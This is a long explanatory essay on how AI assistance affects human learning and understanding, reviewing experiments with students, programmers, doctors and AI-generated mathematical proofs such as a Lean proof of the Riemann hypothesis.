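In late 2023, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran an experiment on practicing mathematics with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025). They divided about fifty classes into three groups. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students then worked on practice problems with a plain chatbot, a tutor with guardrails, or only their notes and textbook. Everyone then took an exam without any help,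 in which each problem closely resembled a practice problem. Both the practice and the exam counted toward their grades.

The chatbot and the tutor both ran on GPT-4, and the working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* reprints their instructions. The plain chatbot was instructed to tutor the student through the problem and to follow the student's instructions carefully, so a student who asked for the answer usually got one. The guarded tutor had the correct solution and a list of common mistakes, both written by teachers. It was instructed to ask for the student's own work before helping, to start with the smallest useful hint, and never to give the full solution.

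| | Practice score, with help | Exam score, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Guarded tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

Students with the plain chatbot did 48% better than the textbook group in practice and 17% worse on the exam, but they did not think they had learned less. Students with the guarded tutor scored more than twice as high as the textbook group in practice and about the same on the exam, though they believed they had done much better.

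The students with the plain chatbot seem to have copied its answers without reading them. When the researchers repeatedly asked it "What is the answer?", it was right only about half the time. If its bad reasoning had confused students, they should have done especially badly on exam problems that matched the ones it got wrong, but they did not. Its arithmetic errors also lowered their practice scores about as much as its reasoning errors, although students could have caught many of the arithmetic errors by reading the solutions.

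Bastani and colleagues changed two things at once by giving the guarded tutor the right answer and having it withhold that answer from students. Their evidence of copying suggests that the withholding mattered more. The exam came straight after the practice, so nobody knows how much of the gap remained by the end of the year. A current model would make far fewer mistakes, which would raise practice scores but probably not the exam scores of students who copy.

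Fifteen minutes with a model may be enough to produce a similar effect. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) paid 354 Americans to solve 15 fraction problems. Some had GPT-5, already supplied with the answers, in a sidebar for the first 12 problems, then lost it without warning. They solved 57% of the last three problems and skipped 20%, while people who had never had it solved 74% and skipped 11%.

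Part of this gap came from how Liu and colleagues chose whose results to count. They left out people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the practice problems. This removed 43 people from the group without AI but only 6 from the group with it, because weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. Liu and colleagues recognized the problem and repeated the experiment with 667 people, this time deciding whom to leave out with a test given before the practice. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and chance could explain the remaining difference in skipping. A smaller third experiment, on reading comprehension, also found worse performance after people lost the AI.

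The participants got the same pay however many problems they solved, so some who skipped may just have been annoyed at losing their helper. Liu and colleagues also asked those with AI how they had used it in the second experiment:

| Use of the AI during practice | Share of the AI group | Problems solved without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 61% | 65% |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% |
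| Not at all | 12% | 89% |

These people had scored about equally well on the first test, but that does not prove that hints are harmless and answers are not. The people who ignored the sidebar did much better than the group that never had one, which scored 77%, and ignoring a sidebar does not teach anyone fractions. They were probably more confident or more determined to begin with, and the people who asked for hints may have been too. The same doubt applies to *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles. People asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once it was gone, but people who are struggling also have more reason to ask.

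Something similar seems to happen outside experiments. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), students now take less time to finish math problems that AI can easily solve, but only when unsupervised. On later supervised tests, they remember less of that material. The study has no data on which students used AI, but if students had simply become less diligent, their work on other problems and under supervision should have changed too.

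### Programmers learning a new library

Programmers often have to learn a new tool while using it to finish a job, and a language model can now finish the job for them. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who knew the programming language Python but not Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. Everyone used Trio to build two features, and half had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on what they had just used.

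The engineers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those without it, according to Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026). The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The engineers without AI had run into more errors, including some caused by misunderstanding Trio, and probably learned from fixing them. The engineers with AI finished only about two minutes sooner, partly because several spent up to 11 minutes composing questions. That time difference could be due to chance.

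The average of 50% conceals a split. From screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin identified six ways of working with the assistant. Three led to average scores below 40%:

- Four engineers had the assistant write all the code. They finished fastest.
- Four began with a question or two and ended up handing over all the code.
- Four relied on it to find errors or check their work. They were slow as well.

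The other three led to average scores of 65% or more, about as good as working without AI:

- Seven asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves. They made many errors and fixed them without help, yet they were faster than everyone except those who had handed over everything.
- Three asked for code together with an explanation of it.
- Two had the assistant write the code, then asked questions until they understood it.

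The last two engineers worked almost the same way as the four who delegated everything, but they asked questions at the end. Two people aren't enough evidence that a few questions afterwards can make up for the learning lost by delegating. Shen and Tamkin also identified these patterns after the fact, and the engineers who asked about concepts might have learned Trio well anyway. The quiz took place minutes after the work. The assistant only answered questions in a sidebar, and Anthropic expects agents, which do more of the work, to affect learning more strongly.

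An older experiment, *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), found no harm. Beginners who had used an early code generator did about as well without it as beginners who had never had one. A week later they did slightly better, though this could be chance. They may have kept up because, after writing code with the generator, they had to modify code by hand.

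### Doctors who already had the skill

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from doctors who used an image-recognition system, not a language model. During a colonoscopy, the doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and the system marks suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centers. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience. After the centers introduced the system, they used it only on some days, so the doctors still did many examinations without it.

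In the three months before the system arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% among patients they examined without the system (145 of 648). The decline remained when Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex.

It would be surprising if such experienced doctors lost a fifth of their detection rate in three months, and the drop has other possible explanations. Poland suspended its screening program on 1 January 2022, so the centers took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, so the doctors may have been busier and their patients different. The rate also fell most at the centers where it had been highest, which tends to happen when early figures are high partly by luck. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in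 Colonoscopy*, adds that the researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking, which could have affected the results significantly.

Even with the system on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than before they started using it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that other trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already declined. But the patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas, in which case the doctors lost less skill than the headline figure implies, or none.

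A later trial in Norway found no deskilling. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had a similar system, while they used it, and after they lost it. They counted polyps of at least 5 millimeters, a rougher measure than adenomas. The experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of patients before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. The inexperienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% with the system and 36.3% after it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found that the inexperienced doctors were no better at the end than at the beginning, so the system had helped them only while they had it. But some of them did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a small change.

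Okumura and colleagues ran the longest study in this field, which covered three years and more than 4,700 colonoscopies. They found no decline in what doctors detected without AI, and doctors who were already good at detection improved. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this reassuring, but notes that the study was done at a single center by a team that included developers of the system. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, identified the Polish study as the only direct evidence of deskilling. The Norwegian and three-year results make it less likely that all doctors who use these systems lose skill, though some might.

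In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported on customer-support agents whose AI system suggested replies to customers. The system's outages were close to a natural experiment in taking the model away. During them, agents who had been using the system still worked faster than they had before they got it. They had probably picked up some of its better phrases, since they read the suggestions all day and decided which ones to send.

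### Brain recordings and a survey

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025) is the most famous study of this subject and one of the weakest. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT asked 54 people to write short essays in three sessions, using ChatGPT, a search engine or neither, while electrodes recorded their brain activity. The ChatGPT users showed the least engagement. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just finished, but this would be expected if ChatGPT had written it.

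Weaker brain activity during a task does not show that a person has lost any ability, since people may also need less effort for things they do well. In a fourth session, nine of the ChatGPT users wrote without it, and nine people who had written unaided got to use it. The former ChatGPT users showed weaker connections between brain regions than people who had practiced unaided, but nine is a very small group. Vitomir Kovanović and Rebecca Marrone, who study education, also pointed out in The Conversation that the unaided writers had had three sessions to get used to the task, while the ChatGPT users were doing it unaided for the first time. Other researchers have criticized the analysis of the recordings.

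In a study by Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues, presented at CHI 2025, a conference on how people use computers, 319 workers described 936 occasions when they had used generative AI at work. Those who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those who were more confident in themselves reported more. *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* (Tankelevitch, Kittur and colleagues, 2025), a summary of a workshop at the same conference, treats this as one sign that AI may discourage critical thinking.

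The survey did not test what anyone could do without AI, and people are poor judges of this. The Turkish students with the plain chatbot did not notice that they had learned less. Thinking less about a task that AI does reliably can also be sensible. The survey would be more worrying if it showed that people stopped checking the AI on tasks where it was often wrong.

### Students who learned more with AI

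Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that ordinary ChatGPT helped students learn. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing or carbon capture, and write an essay about it. Students in half the rooms could use AI. Everyone then took a test without it, and another a week later.

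Students in the rooms that allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others on the first test and 3.9 points higher a week later. They also wrote better essays in the second week, when nobody had AI. These gains are modest. The first test had five questions, so 7.2 points is about a third of a question.

The table compares this result with the earlier ones. Each figure is the difference from people who did not have AI, on the scale used in the meta-analyses of people working with AI. The comparison is rough because the tests differed a lot.

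| | Test without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, plain chatbot | Same session | −0.19 |
| Bastani and colleagues, guarded tutor | Same session | −0.01 |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | Minutes later | −0.20 |
| Shen and Tamkin | Minutes later | −0.74 |
| Contractor and Reyes | Same session | +0.28 |
| Contractor and Reyes | One week later | +0.21 |

The difference in tasks may explain why ChatGPT helped the undergraduates but harmed the Turkish students. Students learn mathematics by solving practice problems, so those who copy the answers miss the practice. The undergraduates had to learn facts and ideas, and time spent writing the essay left less of the 35 minutes for reading. Those with AI spent a smaller share of the time writing and more of it reading and searching. They most often asked ChatGPT to explain concepts. They also could not save time by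 copying, because the session length was nearly fixed. At home, they might have finished early and done something else.

Contractor and Reyes sorted the students who used AI by their ChatGPT conversations. About 61% mostly worked with ChatGPT, 9% had it do the work, and 27% did both. The students who had it do the work handed in better essays than the comparison group in the first week but not in the second. Since only about 70% of the students who could use AI did so, the 9% who had it do the work are probably six or seven people.

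A more carefully prepared AI tutor did better still. In 2025 Greg Kestin and colleagues reported an experiment with 194 physics students at Harvard, who learned one topic from an AI tutor at home and another in an ordinary class, where they worked through problems in groups. The students learned more than twice as much from the tutor, typically in less time. The instructors had given the tutor step-by-step solutions and told it to reveal one step at a time and to encourage students to think first. But the experiment covered only two lessons, with a test right after each. The students also worked alone and at their own pace with the tutor, which might have helped even without AI.

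Results like these do not always carry over to larger groups. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, gave more than 6,000 middle-school students either AI help or ordinary practice software. Students with AI recovered from mistakes in fewer attempts but got through fewer problems. A week later, the most encouraging result was a small, borderline statistically significant gain among students who had AI and had to master each kind of problem before moving on to the next.

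### What the better results have in common

The Turkish experiment provides the best evidence that it matters whether the model gives away the answer, because the researchers, not the students, decided who got which chatbot. But seeing an answer does not necessarily prevent learning. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes an experiment with 274 people. Those who received help written by ChatGPT, which included worked solutions, improved by 17%, while those who received no help improved by less than 2%. A worked solution can teach people who read it, but many of the Turkish students apparently looked only for the final answer.

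Trying the problem first also seems to help. Harsh Kumar and colleagues gave adults practicing mathematics online either explanations written by GPT-4 or only the correct answers. The explanations improved learning, most of all for people who had attempted the problem before reading them. People who try a problem find out which step they cannot do, so they know what to look for in the explanation. Students using the guarded tutor also had to try first, because it prompted them to show their work.

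There is less evidence about the value of asking why an answer is right. The engineers who asked about concepts, the undergraduates who asked for explanations and the people who asked for hints about fractions all did better than those who had the model do the work, but they all chose how to use it. Researchers could settle the question by randomly assigning people to ask the model for answers, ask it for reasons or not ask it anything. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) comes close. It describes an experiment in a university programming course, and its main finding is that a brief lesson improved the way students asked AI for help with learning, though they may not keep asking that way when a deadline is near.

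This is one reason to build the better habits into the tool. In a 12-week chess course run by Stefanos Poulidis and colleagues, some students received AI tips only at times the system selected, while others could also ask for help whenever they liked. The students who could ask improved less. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Personalized AI Tutors Can Help Students Learn* describes a high-school programming course in which every student had the same AI tutor, but the system tailored the practice problems for some of them. Those students scored about 0.15 standard deviations higher on the final exam.

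People who already know something about the subject may also get more out of AI. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 study by David Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. In a study that Tankelevitch and colleagues describe, students who already understood a programming problem asked the AI precise questions, while the others asked vague ones and followed its unproductive suggestions. But in another experiment, adults with less education kept some of their gains, so beginners can sometimes benefit too. The guarded tutor avoided harming students' learning, but they learned no more than students with a textbook.

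### Months and years

Very few experiments with language models have lasted longer than a few weeks. André Barcaui tested 120 undergraduates 45 days after they had studied a topic with or without ChatGPT, and those who had used it remembered less, scoring 57.5% against 68.5% for the others. Akgun and Toker (2026), in *Do Gains from Generative AI–Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?*, followed students for seven weeks after they had used AI to attempt problems before a lesson. They assigned some students to study afterwards with AI however they liked and others to answer questions from memory at intervals, and how much the students retained depended on which kind of practice they did.

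These studies followed people for weeks after brief use of AI, so they don't show what happens when people use it for years. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference in results between shorter and longer courses of AI use. That is weak reassurance, because the courses in such research seldom last more than a few months.

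Small losses in learning could stay small or accumulate. Suppose a student who copies answers learns one-sixth less of each topic. If the topics are unrelated, the student ends the year one-sixth behind. But if each topic builds on the last, the losses multiply, and the student learns only (5/6)⁴, or 48%, as much of the fourth topic as a classmate who doesn't copy. The loss could also shrink if the student notices it and stops copying, but most of the Turkish students with the plain chatbot kept asking it for answers through all four sessions.

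The closest thing to evidence over several years comes from competitive programming, in which people race to solve puzzles by writing code. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a practice and contest website, from 2018 to 2025. The researchers looked for a pattern in practice records that suggests users were handing work to AI. Among most users, those who showed the pattern more strongly tended to improve more slowly. This did not hold among those who had qualified for two major international competitions, and some of them even did better in contests without AI. The researchers suggest that people who let AI replace their practice do not qualify in the first place. But the pattern is only an indirect sign of AI use, and programmers who were losing interest might also have practiced differently and improved more slowly.

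AI companies' records of how millions of people use their models show what those people get done with AI, but not what they could do without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) calls this the "stock–formation gap". Usage data show people using skills they already have, while experiments that can detect new skills forming are too small to show what is happening across a whole profession. The paper does not claim that AI is already eroding skills on a large scale.

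Nobody has yet randomly assigned people to work with or without a language model for several years and then tested them all without it. By the end of such an experiment, the model would be long out of date, and some of the tested skills might no longer matter. The researchers would also need people willing to go without AI for years, and METR already has trouble finding programmers who will do so for a single task.

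## Solving a problem without understanding the solution

In the experiments on learning, somebody always knew how to solve the problems, so a student who had copied an answer could still find a teacher to explain it. Language models now solve problems that no person has solved, and at first there may be nobody who can explain the solution. Engelbart's definition of augmentation included both comprehending problems and solving them, but people can now obtain a solution without understanding it. This is clearest in mathematics, where a computer can confirm that a proof is correct before anyone understands why it works.

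### A proof in 17 million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is about the zeta function. *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026) starts with the function's simplest form, the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ and so on, and shows that multiplying together one factor for each prime number gives the same total. This connects a function defined with all the whole numbers to the primes. Mathematicians extend the function to the complex numbers, which form a plane. The hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the function equals zero only on one vertical line in that plane. If so, a standard formula for counting primes is never far wrong. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the formula would miss by at most about 1.1 million.

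On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. He released it only in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and it ran to 17 million lines. Reading one line per second without sleeping would take 197 days. One program checked it in less than 28 minutes, according to Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

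The next day the maintainers of Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people had compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two independent tools had confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement. Several separately written checkers had accepted the proof, and two of these have themselves been proved, assuming ordinary set theory, never to accept a false proof. So the hypothesis is about as certain as anything in mathematics. But only the first ground required anyone to understand number theory, and then only well enough to understand the question.

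People understood little of the proof. On the day of the release, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) ranked three new AI-assisted proofs by how "digested" they were and put this one last. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who promotes Lean, as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Alpöge had joked that a written version came to more than 250,000 pages, but the real figure was about 60,000, according to *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026).

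Even Alpöge understood only part of the solution. He had chosen the general approach after working through a simpler case, but Claude then used areas of number theory he had not mastered. Engelbart assumed that the key decision in solving a problem comes from a person's mental structure, but Alpöge says some of the key decisions here came from Claude.

On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Torres (2026) writes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that another mathematician had already spent months studying the draft. Within about eight hours of the posting, readers using AI models had told Vakil about problems in it. Masullo presumably understood his argument far better than Alpöge understood Claude's, but his understanding did not make the argument correct.

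Understanding began to improve within days. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted two shorter Lean proofs of the same theorems. The compact one has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length, and passed the same kinds of checks. Sernau's team calls the other, which has about 300,000 lines, the readable edition, so the shortest proof is apparently not the easiest to follow.

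Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is a 265-page guide in the style of classical number theory, written with three AI systems. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further statements, none of which it proves outright. Rubinstein had got this far two days after the release, but the missing parts contain most of the difficulty. By 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians were crowding into a Cambridge lecture theater to hear a number theorist talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

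### A proof that people could soon rewrite

People understood the solution to another famous problem, which AI had solved a month earlier, much faster. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and the task is to find out whether all of them can hold at once. With *n* variables there are 2ⁿ combinations to try. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, is the conjecture that every method needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps, for some fixed *c* above zero. If *c* were 0.1, every ten extra variables would double that minimum.

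OpenAI announced a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 26 October 2026, with a written paper and a Lean proof. In its algorithm, the number corresponding to *c* shrinks toward zero as the puzzles get larger. Two days later, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had already posted simpler proofs. These were simpler because they used a slower algorithm than OpenAI's, which was still fast enough to refute the hypothesis. Within a month, Siggy's blog post *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis* (2026) outlined the argument for general readers. Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass then published an elementary, self-contained proof in 18 pages. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) quotes them as saying that the main ideas were their own, but that they had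 used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem and explore possible constructions.

Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that a Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. The archive that hosts the paper labels it "Human understanding: some parts", a label that few earlier mathematics papers would have needed. So for a short time the solution existed and no person understood it. Several people then came to understand it well enough to improve the explanation.

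The Riemann proof probably required people to learn more than the refutation did. Complexity theorists could start from a written paper and leave out whatever the refutation did not need. The Riemann proof came without a paper, and Torres cites a number theorist who thought it drew on most of the number theory of the last fifty years.

### What a proof is for

Mathematicians argued about a similar case after 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-color theorem, which says that four colors are enough for any flat map if neighboring regions must differ. They reduced all possible maps to well over a thousand arrangements of regions, and a computer spent about 1,200 hours checking them. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that nobody could survey such a proof, and that accepting it meant letting a kind of experiment into mathematics. Later work removed most of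 the doubt about whether the proof was right. By 1997 another team had reduced the list to 633 arrangements, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier had a proof assistant (a program like Lean) check the whole argument. Still, no one can hold 633 cases in mind and see why four colors are enough.

In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), William Thurston interpreted the controversy as a sign that people wanted to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem was true. He thought doubt had never been the main issue. He compared the situation to beginners with a computer who print the first 10,000 primes and then discover that they did not really want a list. Thurston thought the purpose of mathematics was to advance human understanding, and that theorems were one means of doing so.

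Thurston had learned this partly from his own mistake. As a young man he proved theorems about foliations (ways of dividing a space into layers) very quickly, but others found his papers hard to learn from. Within a few years people were leaving the field because they thought he would soon finish it. In his next field he spent more time teaching others how he thought, and that field grew. The precedent is worrying because a model could drive people out of a field much faster than Thurston did. Torres notes that in October OpenAI released 377 mathematical results, most of them from a single prompt.

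De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that a proof ought to be intelligible and shareable, because what makes it special is that a person can in principle check it without taking anyone's word for it. This argument supports less than they want it to, since anyone with a large enough computer can run the Lean checks, and dozens of people did. They had to trust some software, but most mathematicians have never checked the longest human proofs either. Quanta Magazine (2021) describes how even Peter Scholze, one of the world's leading mathematicians, finished a proof so convoluted that he doubted he could rebuild it in his head, and asked for help checking it with Lean. The people who translated it had to work through every step, and Scholze said he came to understand better why it worked. Claude did this translation for Alpöge, so people missed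 that chance to learn.

The obvious reply to Thurston is that a correct result is useful no matter who understands it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it relieved pain. Mathematics has similar cases. In 1976 Gary Miller published a fast test for whether a number is prime, but it was certain to work only if a generalized form of the Riemann hypothesis was true. Alpöge's proof also covers that form, so a programmer can now rely on Miller's test without reading the proof.

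But certainty alone changed little in practice, because mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis and a fast test that does not depend on it has existed since 2002. The Exponential Time result was more surprising, but the algorithm has no practical use. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the version with the best theoretical speed tries every combination unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe.

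Knowing that the hypothesis is false helps researchers who had stopped looking for faster methods because it seemed to rule them out. But they will probably need the ideas in the proof to find such methods. In both cases, most of the value depends on people understanding the solution, or on a model that can also do the next piece of research. The reply to Thurston is much stronger when someone mainly needs the result, as with a drug that works.

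### Asking authors to explain themselves

Until recently, a new theorem was fair evidence that its author understood something, because there was hardly any other way to get one. The program committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, writes in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors and reviewers may both use AI, but an author may submit at most five papers, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. In effect, the committee accepts that a machine may find the solution but wants a person to understand it. Even with these rules, the public list of submissions reached 1,665 in November, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years.

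Universities have the same difficulty when they hire. Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (2026) reports a proposal from a group of theory faculty that hiring committees consider any of a candidate's works from before July 2026 and at most three from then onward, and test how well the candidate understands them. This should work better than the video, because answering an unexpected question is harder than reading aloud a script that a model wrote. Neither measure rewards an author for helping other people understand.

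In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, Terence Tao argued for a broader change, in which mathematicians would care less about who proves something first and more about digesting proofs, which includes explaining them and finding each result's "right proof rather than its first proof". Departments would have to hire people who do this, even though a model may soon be good at it too.

### Views of something nobody can read

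In 1962 Engelbart imagined a structure of symbols inside the computer that would record how a person's ideas were related, far more accurately than paper could. This structure might be "nearly incomprehensible" to anyone who inspected it directly, except in tiny pieces. But people would not need to inspect it, because they could tell the computer what they wanted to understand at that moment, and it would "stretch, bend, fold, extract, and cut" to assemble a suitable view for the screen. If they changed something in the view, the computer would change the structure to match and point out some of the inconsistencies.

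The Riemann proof and the guides to it look a lot like this. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) is an illustrated map that links each step to the Lean code and reduces the argument to three parts. Roughly, they are:

1. A certain weighted sum over the primes stays below a limit throughout some very long stretches of numbers.
2. If the zeta function had a zero to the right of the line, the sum could not stay below that limit.
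3. Zeros off the line come in mirror-image pairs, so if there are none on the right, there are none on the left.

This is a view in Engelbart's sense, and a reader can ask a language model for other views. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 made Dunn's pages on the zeta function, where visitors can switch on primes one at a time and see which whole numbers they can make by multiplying those primes.

Engelbart's system differs in two important ways. First, its structure held ideas that the user was building, so each view reminded people of their own thinking. Claude built much of the Riemann proof, so a mathematician may first encounter an idea through a view of it. Second, Engelbart's computer made its views by fixed translation rules, much as NLS always built a table of contents from the actual headings. A language model composes an explanation, which can be wrong even if the proof is right.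 Torres cites a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, which found that the Lean version of OpenAI's earlier proof about the equations of fluid flow did not correspond to the written one. Someone could have followed the whole written argument and still not known why the Lean proof worked.

### Telling understanding from the feeling of it

An accurate explanation may also make people feel they understand something when they don't. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zippers and flush toilets. People rated their understanding lower after trying to write out how the devices worked. The three-part summary of the Riemann proof may have a similar effect. Readers can easily see how the second and third parts complete the argument, but the first part is the hard one, and the summary gives no reason to believe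 it.

A person passes the comprehension test if they can explain why an answer is right and what would change it. A good way to test someone's understanding of a proof is to ask about a case the explanation did not mention. For example, someone who has read about the new 3-SAT algorithm could be asked whether it also speeds up the traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. Computer scientists can translate that problem into 3-SAT, so a reader with only a vague idea of the result would probably say yes.

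Fortnow explains that the new algorithm wouldn't solve the route problem faster, because translating the problem into a puzzle creates too many variables. If a route through 100 cities became a puzzle with 10,000 variables, and the algorithm cut the exponent from 10,000 to 1,000, it would still take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps. The best existing method for the original problem takes roughly 2¹⁰⁰.

Researchers could use such questions to compare explanations. They could give some mathematicians a model's account of a proof and others a specialist's lecture, ask both groups how well they understood it, and then take the model away. Each person would try to find a gap deliberately left in a copy of the proof and adapt its method to a related problem. If an explanation raised people's confidence but not their performance, it would have given them only a feeling of understanding.

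For the Riemann proof, it may be hard to find an examiner who understands enough to write the questions or mark the answers. Lean could do some of the marking. A mathematician who thinks one step would still hold under a weaker assumption can write out the new argument, and Lean can check it even if nobody else understands it yet. But if Claude writes out the argument, a correct answer is no evidence that the mathematician understands the proof.

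## What decides whether models are used to augment or to replace

A mathematician who wants to understand the Riemann proof can question Claude about it for weeks, while one who only wants a new theorem can ask the same model to prove it. How they use it could depend on how its makers designed the tool, on the mathematicians' own habits and training, or on what they and their employers stand to gain. These causes overlap, since companies build what customers will choose and people get used to what companies build, but there is some separate evidence for each.

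### Tools that keep people thinking

In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (2017), Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen objected to picturing AI as an oracle that people consult for answers, which they called cognitive outsourcing. They hoped AI could instead give people new concepts and operations to think with, as Engelbart had wanted computers to do.

Carter and Nielsen's main example was a tool for designing fonts. A neural network learned from more than 50,000 fonts to describe each one with forty numbers. To represent boldness, they subtracted the average numbers for the other fonts from the average numbers for bold fonts. Adding the difference to any font's numbers makes it bolder, so a user can control boldness with a slider. Because the network learned from fonts made by human designers, it keeps the gaps inside letters open as they get bolder. A simpler program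 might close those gaps by thickening every stroke.

Someone who plays with the sliders may start to think of boldness as a direction in which any letter can move. But Carter and Nielsen did not test whether users do, and a user can get a good bold font without noticing what happened to the gaps.

By April 2025, chatbots could do whole tasks. That month, 56 researchers and designers met in Yokohama for the CHI workshop on tools for thought and looked for reasons not to use chatbots that way. Tankelevitch and colleagues describe a common aim, "process-oriented" support, in which AI helps people with difficulties as they solve a problem themselves. With this support, people reason forward from the facts instead of backward from an answer the AI has given them.

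In 2024, Zelun Tony Zhang and colleagues tested two kinds of decision support with 32 professional pilots, who had to choose another airport when they could not land at the planned one. A conventional system recommends an airport, and the pilot checks the recommendation. The alternative continuously pointed out relevant information about the surrounding airports and left the choice to the pilot. This helped pilots consider matters the system did not cover, though it did not always keep them reasoning from the information toward a choice. They decided faster with both kinds of support, so withholding the recommendation may not be the best design.

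One prototype from the workshop, by Castañeda and colleagues, helps people work out what they want before they decide. It might show the manager with the delivery vans a cheap courier that is late one day in ten, then one that costs 15% more and is never late. If she prefers the second, she learns that she cares about reliability, and she can add it to her criteria, rank it and look at new options. Another prototype, by Wang and Chilton, helps people find patterns in a collection of articles or videos. The AI groups similar examples, proposes a structure they share, and produces contrasting examples to refine it. The person judges and corrects the pattern, and the cycle repeats.

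A better-tested idea is to make people think before they see the AI's answer. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues asked 199 people to replace an ingredient in a meal to lower its carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions, some of them wrong. Some participants immediately saw the suggestion and an explanation, while others had to make their own choice first, wait, or ask for it. These obstacles made people less likely to accept wrong suggestions. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, and the benefit was larger for those who liked thinking hard.

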